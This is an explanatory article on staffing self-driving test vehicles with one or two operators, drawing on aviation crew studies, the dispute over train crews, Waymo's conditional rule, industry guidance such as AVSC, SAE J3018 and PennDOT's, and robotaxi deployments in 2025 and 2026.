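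Having two pilots did not solve every problem. The electrical failure repeatedly shut down the equipment that kept the cabin pressurized, and crews had to reset it. No crew did, and 17 of the 18 lost cabin pressure, including all six that had two pilots on duty throughout. None of the crews understood that manual pressure control worked only while the equipment was running. A second person can catch a slip but is less helpful when neither person knows what they need to know. For example, two test-car operators who don't know that their software ignores jaywalkers may both wait for it to brake.

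The experiment probably overstates how much worse pilots would perform alone in an aircraft designed for one pilot. The 737's cockpit is built for two, and the participants had trained to fly in pairs. Airline pilots also have an interest in keeping the second pilot's job, which could affect how they rate safety but is less likely to affect which checklist they open.

### Europe's decision on smaller crews

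European regulators have since considered two ways to reduce airline crews. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), two pilots would be on duty for the busy parts of a flight, but one could rest during the cruise. In single-pilot operations (SiPOs), only one pilot would be aboard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both from the Dutch and German aerospace centers, and *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assesses the risks.

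AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in a current cockpit would be as safe as two. They concluded that EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main unsolved problems as pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, also raises workload and security, and argues that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot.

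EASA has not banned the idea permanently, but it has no timetable for changing the rules and told AFM that single-pilot airline flights were "not foreseeable in the next decade". Airbus accepted the conclusions and said it expected pilots to remain central to flying.

In 1981, McLucas and colleagues could not find a difference between two crew sizes and accepted the smaller one. In 2025, the European researchers could not show that the crew sizes were equally safe, and EASA kept the larger one. Part of the reason for the different decisions is that two-pilot jets already had a long record in 1981, whereas airlines have no comparable record of flying large jets with one pilot, because the rules do not allow it. Still, when there is little evidence, the outcome depends heavily on which side has to prove its case.

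### The dispute over train crews

American railroads and their unions have disagreed over the same question of proof. A freight train usually has an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who has no driving controls. In 2016, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, proposed requiring at least two people on most trains. It admitted it had no reliable statistics showing whether one-person crews were safer or less safe than larger ones. The FRA withdrew the proposal in 2019, but a federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. In April 2024, the agency issued a rule that generally required two people. To start running trains with one person, a railroad would usually have to assess the risks and get the FRA's approval.

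Railroads argued that nobody had shown two-person crews to be safer. They pointed to single-driver trains in other countries and to positive train control, a system that can automatically stop a train before certain kinds of accidents. They also said a conductor in a truck could do some of the work for several trains.

Unions replied that positive train control does only part of what a conductor does. A conductor can help the engineer stay alert, notice a missed signal, inspect a broken-down train and uncouple cars to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing. A conductor in a truck might take a long time to arrive.

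Both sides of the debate over train crew size had to account for the 2013 disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in which a runaway oil train killed 47 people. A lone engineer had parked it for the night without setting enough hand brakes. A second person might have set more or questioned the number, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that a two-person crew would have prevented the accident. No one was aboard when the train began to roll, so the case has more to do with checking a task than with watching the track.

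### What applies to test cars

A passenger-seat operator is in some ways more like a flight engineer or a train conductor than a copilot, because they normally can't take over the controls. But an aircraft without a flight engineer still had two people who could each fly it, while a test vehicle without a passenger-seat operator has only one person aboard and nobody to wake them if they fall asleep.

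Flight engineers often sat facing a side panel, which gave them a poor view. That is also a weak argument against a second operator in a car, because the operator in the passenger seat faces forward and has a real chance of noticing a hazard when the driver looks down.

The strongest argument for removing the flight engineer was that reliable equipment had taken over much of the work. Boeing expected the electronic flight displays on the 757 and 767 to run for 1,500 hours between failures, and designers added backups for critical systems. Uber's test cars had trouble averaging 13 miles between interventions. These figures measure different things, but they show why automation can justify a smaller crew in an airliner but may not in a test car, whose software is unfinished.

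Test-car software also changes often, which can make a crew trial outdated. A company could tie crew size to the software instead of setting a fixed date for ending two-person crews. For example, one person could test a version that two-person crews have already driven for some time, and the second person could return after a major update or a move to a new city.

The simulator results are less useful for judging how a crew would handle a sudden emergency. The NASA pilots had minutes to divide the work and find a checklist, while a crew in Tempe would have had only seconds. Two operators can still discuss early signs of a problem, such as the car hesitating at a junction or its display showing a cyclist in the wrong place, and agree that the driver should take over before the hazard becomes urgent.

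## How test vehicles are staffed across the industry

When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, most of Uber's rivals that described their crews publicly put two people in each test car. Waymo was an exception. Since 2015, it had used one driver when it considered the hardware and software proven, and two when something was new.

### Rivals' crews in 2018

Four days after the crash, Jalopnik contacted all 52 companies with a California permit to test self-driving cars. Its article *Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber* reports that two-person crews were the norm among the companies that replied and that only Waymo said it used single drivers. The article describes crews at four developers but does not give the number of replies.

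Ford and its self-driving unit, Argo AI, divided the work much as Uber once had. The driver watched the road while the passenger-seat operator followed the system's performance on a laptop. At Toyota, the second operator watched a display of what the car detected, and a company spokesman said the two people were "in constant verbal communication". Nissan paired its driver with a test engineer, who sat in the passenger seat or the back.

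An engineer in the back can run the software and take notes, but has a poorer view of the road ahead. Two-person crews therefore had quite different chances of spotting a hazard, depending on where the second person sat.

Beene and Levin (2019) report in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two safety drivers. They wrote this more than a year and a half after the crash, so it is only weak evidence of what Cruise did in March 2018.

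Waymo's answer shows that not all of Uber's competitors used two operators at the time, although people sometimes say they did. There may have been other exceptions that went unreported, because a company that sent drivers out alone had little reason to tell a reporter so that week.

The survey also counted each company equally, regardless of how many miles it drove. Nissan had driven about 5,000 miles on California roads the year before. At $1.20 a mile, the estimate for Uber's second operators, a second person in the car would have cost Nissan about $6,000 for the year. A small program can easily afford two people in every car, but the pressure to cut crews grows with mileage. Waymo had spent six years developing self-driving cars and logged a million miles before it adopted single drivers.

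### Waymo's conditional rule

Waymo told Jalopnik that it used a single driver only in cars with "validated hardware and software". It used two people when the hardware, software or driver was new, or when the car was in a new city or on a new type of road.

Under these conditions, the second person rides along when the driver knows least about what the car will do. New software can fail in ways nobody has seen, and engineers want more notes about it. A new city has junctions the software has never handled. A new driver has not yet learned how the car tends to behave, and an experienced colleague can explain it.

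The rule was less strict than it sounds, because Waymo itself decided when software was validated. Waymo did not give Jalopnik a number of miles or a maximum failure rate. An update can also change how a car behaves at a junction it has crossed hundreds of times, so a company has to decide which updates are large enough to bring back the second person.

The conditions also left out the driver's alertness. After the freeway crash that June, Waymo put two drivers in each car on night shifts. This added a condition about when people work to a rule that had mostly concerned the technology.

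The software is less likely to meet something new on a familiar road, but the driver is more likely to get bored, as on Uber's loop in Tempe.

### Why better software can need more supervision

Under Waymo's rule, proven software is a reason to use fewer people. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) gives a reason for caution: it argues that a company has to consider both the failures it expects and how well people can supervise a car that fails in those ways.

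One classification divides test cars into five groups by how often the software fails. If it fails dangerously every few seconds, the supervisor should end the test. If it fails moderately often, the driver stays alert because the next failure may be only minutes away, but can still tire or respond badly. Cars that fail infrequently are the most dangerous, because they still fail too often to be safe without help but not often enough to keep a driver attentive. Cars that fail very rarely are safer, particularly if they can detect their own failures and warn the driver in time. In the last group, the software is believed to almost never fail, and the driver is there in case that belief is wrong.

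This is a more detailed version of Templeton's suspected "valley of danger". Koopman and Osyk's curves are hypothetical too, so they show how a valley could arise but not where it lies for a particular car.

The table uses invented numbers to show what such a valley would mean for crew size. It assumes that a second person catches half of the failures the driver misses.

| Car needs help every | Driver misses | Uncaught failures per million miles, one person | Uncaught failures per million miles, two people |
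|---|---|---|---|
| 20 miles | 1 in 20,000 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 100,000 miles | 1 in 5 | 2 | 1 |

The software in the middle row needs help one-fiftieth as often as the software in the top row, yet four times as many failures get past a lone driver. A second person is most useful in the middle row, catching five failures per million miles. At $1.20 a mile, the second person costs $240,000 for each failure caught, compared with $960,000 in the top row and $1.2 million in the bottom row. A company that sends drivers out alone as soon as takeovers become rare may be removing the second person when they are most useful.

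The second person gets bored too, so the 50% catch rate in the middle row may be too optimistic. But even a 25% catch rate in that row would prevent 2.5 uncaught failures per million miles, twice as many as in the top row.

### Showing that supervision works

Koopman and Osyk want each company to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its testing is acceptably safe. Koopman and Osyk list three things that a credible one should include:

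- The supervisor is alert and can respond to a failure in time.
- The supervisor handles failures adequately.
- The kinds of failure the car has, and how often it has them, are compatible with effective supervision.

None of these conditions specifies a crew size, so a company could try to meet them with one operator. Uber would have struggled to meet them in early 2018 because it seldom checked its cabin video and its software could misjudge a pedestrian without sounding an alarm.

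The evidence is hard to collect because good drivers rarely miss a failure. To be 95 percent confident that its drivers miss fewer than one failure in 1,000, a company would need to observe about 3,000 failures without a miss. If the car needs help once every 1,000 miles, that would take about three million miles of driving. A company would have to rely partly on staged failures on a closed track, where drivers expect trouble, and on indirect measures such as how often drivers look away from the road.

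The argument also goes out of date as the software improves. Koopman and Osyk therefore want companies to revisit the safety case during testing and warn against assuming that more mature software needs less rigorous supervision.

### What should change before a crew shrinks

A company that wants to move from two operators to one could work through these steps in order, keeping the second person until it has completed all of them:

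1. **Reduce the logging.** The company replaces most of the tagging with automatic recording while the second person is still aboard. Engineers can then compare the automatic records with the tagger's notes and see what the software fails to record.
2. **Test the software version.** Two-person crews drive each major version for a set distance. The company records the type of each failure as well as the number, because a failure without an alarm is harder for a lone driver to catch.
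3. **Limit the roads.** Lone drivers use only roads where two-person crews have already tested that version. They vary their routes so that they do not repeat one loop all day.
4. **Limit the speed.** Solo driving begins on slow streets, where drivers have more time to react and a collision does less harm.
5. **Limit the hours.** Solo driving begins in the daytime and in short spells. Night shifts keep two people for longer.
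6. **Check the driver monitoring.** The company tests its camera alerts while a colleague is still in the car, and makes sure that someone is available to respond to them at every hour when people drive alone.
7. **Run a trial.** The company assigns some shifts to one person and others to two, then compares long glances away from the road and late takeovers. It decides beforehand which results would bring back the second person.

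Logging comes first because any tagging that remains becomes the driver's job when the colleague leaves, as it did at Uber.

A company should not let a good result on one step make up for a bad result on another. Excellent software, for example, does not keep a driver awake at 3 a.m. and may make it harder to stay awake. The same rule applies after the company switches to one-person crews. If it then moves a lone driver to a new city or installs a major update, the second person should return even if everything else has stayed the same.

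A spoken warning from the second person is more likely to come in time on slow streets than on fast roads, where each crash is likely to be worse. On fast roads, the second person may help most by keeping the driver attentive and suggesting an early takeover.

### Pennsylvania's rule, and what replaced it

In July 2018, Pennsylvania tied crew size to the posted speed limit. The state's transportation department, PennDOT, wrote that on roads with a limit above 25 mph "there must be a secondary safety associate present in the vehicle". This applied even when the car itself was traveling below 25 mph. PennDOT's *Automated Vehicle Testing Guidance* (2018) put the second person in the front passenger seat if the vehicle had one.

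PennDOT defined the second person as someone who qualified as a safety driver and could provide "support, guidance, relief or other support services". A qualified second person can provide relief by taking over the driving after a break, which an engineer trained only to use the laptop cannot do. PennDOT also wanted the ADS on/off control within easy reach of both people.

A company could still use one driver on faster roads if it gave PennDOT evidence of an "enhanced performance driver training plan" to review. PennDOT did not specify how much training was enough. Training can teach drivers to react well in an emergency, but it is less likely to keep them attentive through hours of uneventful driving.

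The policy was voluntary despite the word "must", according to Informed Infrastructure's *PennDOT Issues Guidance for Increased Safety Oversight of Highly Automated Vehicles*. Companies that complied could receive an authorization letter valid for one year.

Pennsylvania has since replaced this system. A state law that took effect in July 2023 made PennDOT the sole regulator of highly automated vehicles, and in October 2024 PennDOT adopted guidelines that let certified companies operate without anyone in the driver's seat. PennDOT's *AV Operations in PA* lists the 2018 application form as archived and directs companies to a certificate of compliance instead.

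The law's section on operating the vehicles allows them to run "with or without" a driver and sets no crew size, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. If the ADS in an empty vehicle fails and can no longer do all the driving, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe condition. If a driver is aboard, either the driver or the vehicle can do this.

In six years, Pennsylvania went from asking for two-person crews on most roads to allowing vehicles to run without a crew. Running without a crew depends on the vehicle recognizing that it has failed, which Uber's software did not do in the Tempe crash.

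### What the industry's guidance recommends

The industry consortium AVSC, in its November 2019 advice on test drivers, recommends having at least two people in the vehicle during early-stage testing, so that the driver can focus on safety while the crew as a whole monitors the systems and surroundings.

AVSC takes its definition of "early stage" from a US defense guidebook, in which it means demonstrating a prototype in the environment where it will operate. Almost any unfinished self-driving car on a public road fits. But a company could decide that its system was no longer an early prototype and stop using two people, much as Waymo could decide that its software was validated.

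AVSC acknowledges the problem that Koopman and Osyk describe, and suggests that driver monitoring may become more important as failures become rarer. It therefore recommends using a second person while the software is immature and relying more on cameras as the software matures. This makes sense if the second person is there mainly to share the work, because immature software produces more to watch and write down. But the need to keep the driver attentive grows as the software improves, so the recommendation makes less sense if that is the second person's main purpose.

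The rest of AVSC's advice covers how the two people should work together:

- The company gives each person specific tasks, but either one can raise any concern.
- Neither person uses a personal electronic device while the ADS is driving. The second person can use the equipment needed to monitor the system.
- Conversation is limited to the safe operation of the vehicle.
- As a baseline, the crew takes a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving. The company adjusts this for the difficulty of the roads and the maturity of the software.

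The limit on conversation might remove one of the benefits of company on an empty road.

AVSC's members develop self-driving vehicles, and the document contains practices they could agree on, so it is a reasonable guide to what large developers considered normal in 2019. It is not independent evidence that two people are safer than one. Companies can choose whether to follow it.

A year later, SAE International incorporated AVSC's advice into its own guidance, *J3018* (2020), which it also upgraded from an information report to a recommended practice. SAE advises companies to pair novice testers with experienced ones, which resembles Waymo's rule for new drivers. A company that is hiring quickly would therefore need more two-person crews, even if its software had not changed.

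SAE also recommends that a qualified person assess the risk before anyone adjusts the ADS software during a road test. These adjustments are a strong reason to have an engineer on board, because a driver cannot safely edit software while watching the road.

The trade article *SAE updates standards for AV test drivers* reports that SAE recommends two people per vehicle, and says that drivers need different skills at different stages. Drivers in early prototypes should learn emergency handling and evasive driving because they have to intervene more often. The December 2020 edition of SAE's J3018 was still current in June 2026.

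BSI, Britain's national standards body, takes a narrower approach in *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling. Guide* (PAS 1884, 2021). The guide covers the selection, training and testing of safety operators, whether they sit in the vehicle or stand where they can see it. Its stated scope does not mention crew size and explicitly excludes the role of the test engineer in the vehicle. A British company that uses the guide to train its drivers therefore has to look elsewhere for advice on what the person in the next seat should do.

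### Who rode in the vehicles in 2025 and early 2026

By 2025, several companies were carrying passengers or freight without a human driver. Some still kept an employee aboard, but you could not always tell the employee's job from where they sat.

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with one employee monitoring from the front passenger seat and nobody in the driver's seat. In a two-person crew, the passenger-seat operator warns the driver. Tesla's monitor had no driver to warn and had to stop the car directly. The monitor also could not swerve without a steering wheel, and had no colleague to notice a lapse in attention.

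In September 2025, Tesla moved the monitor to the driver's seat for Austin trips that used highways. That gave the monitor access to the wheel and pedals on roads where stopping in a lane can itself cause a crash. In January 2026, Tesla began running some of its Austin cars without an employee inside.

Aurora, a self-driving truck developer, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the trucks. Aurora said that its system would still do all the driving. Although the observer sat where a safety driver would, the company did not depend on that person to take over.

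Uber no longer develops its own self-driving cars. In a deal announced in December 2020, it sold its self-driving unit, which had returned to two-person crews, to Aurora. Uber now offers rides in other companies' vehicles, so staffing varies by partner and city. Waymo's cars on Uber's network in Austin had no employee aboard in 2025, while Avride started in Dallas that December with a specialist in the driver's seat. In Abu Dhabi, the Chinese developer WeRide began its service on Uber with safety operators and started carrying passengers without them in November 2025.

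| Company and place | Employees known to be aboard | Seat | Stage | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Austin | One | Front passenger | Passenger service | June 2025 |
| Tesla, Austin trips using highways | One | Driver | Passenger service | September 2025 |
| Tesla, some Austin cars | None | – | Passenger service | January 2026 |
| Aurora, Dallas–Houston | One observer | Driver | Commercial freight | May 2025 |
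| Waymo, New York | At least one | Driver | Testing | August 2025 |
| Zoox, Las Vegas | None | No driver's seat | Passenger service | September 2025 |
| Avride on Uber, Dallas | At least one | Driver | Passenger service | December 2025 |
| WeRide on Uber, Abu Dhabi | None | – | Passenger service | November 2025 |

Zoox, which Amazon owns, cannot put a safety driver in its robotaxi because the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. The company also tests its software in modified Toyota SUVs with a person at the wheel. That person can catch the software's mistakes, but the SUV differs from the robotaxi in size, shape and braking, so Zoox has to test the robotaxi separately.

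Waymo's New York permit required a trained specialist behind the wheel. That requirement does not show whether a second person was also in the car, though the rule Waymo described in 2018 would have called for one in a new city. Many announcements about testing are similarly ambiguous, because "a specialist behind the wheel" can describe a crew of one or two.

California's annual public reports on disengagements have had a similar gap. They have included a column for whether a driver was present, but not one for a second operator. Adding that column would be an easy way to let outsiders compare one-person and two-person crews, although they would still have to account for companies using two people in their least reliable cars.
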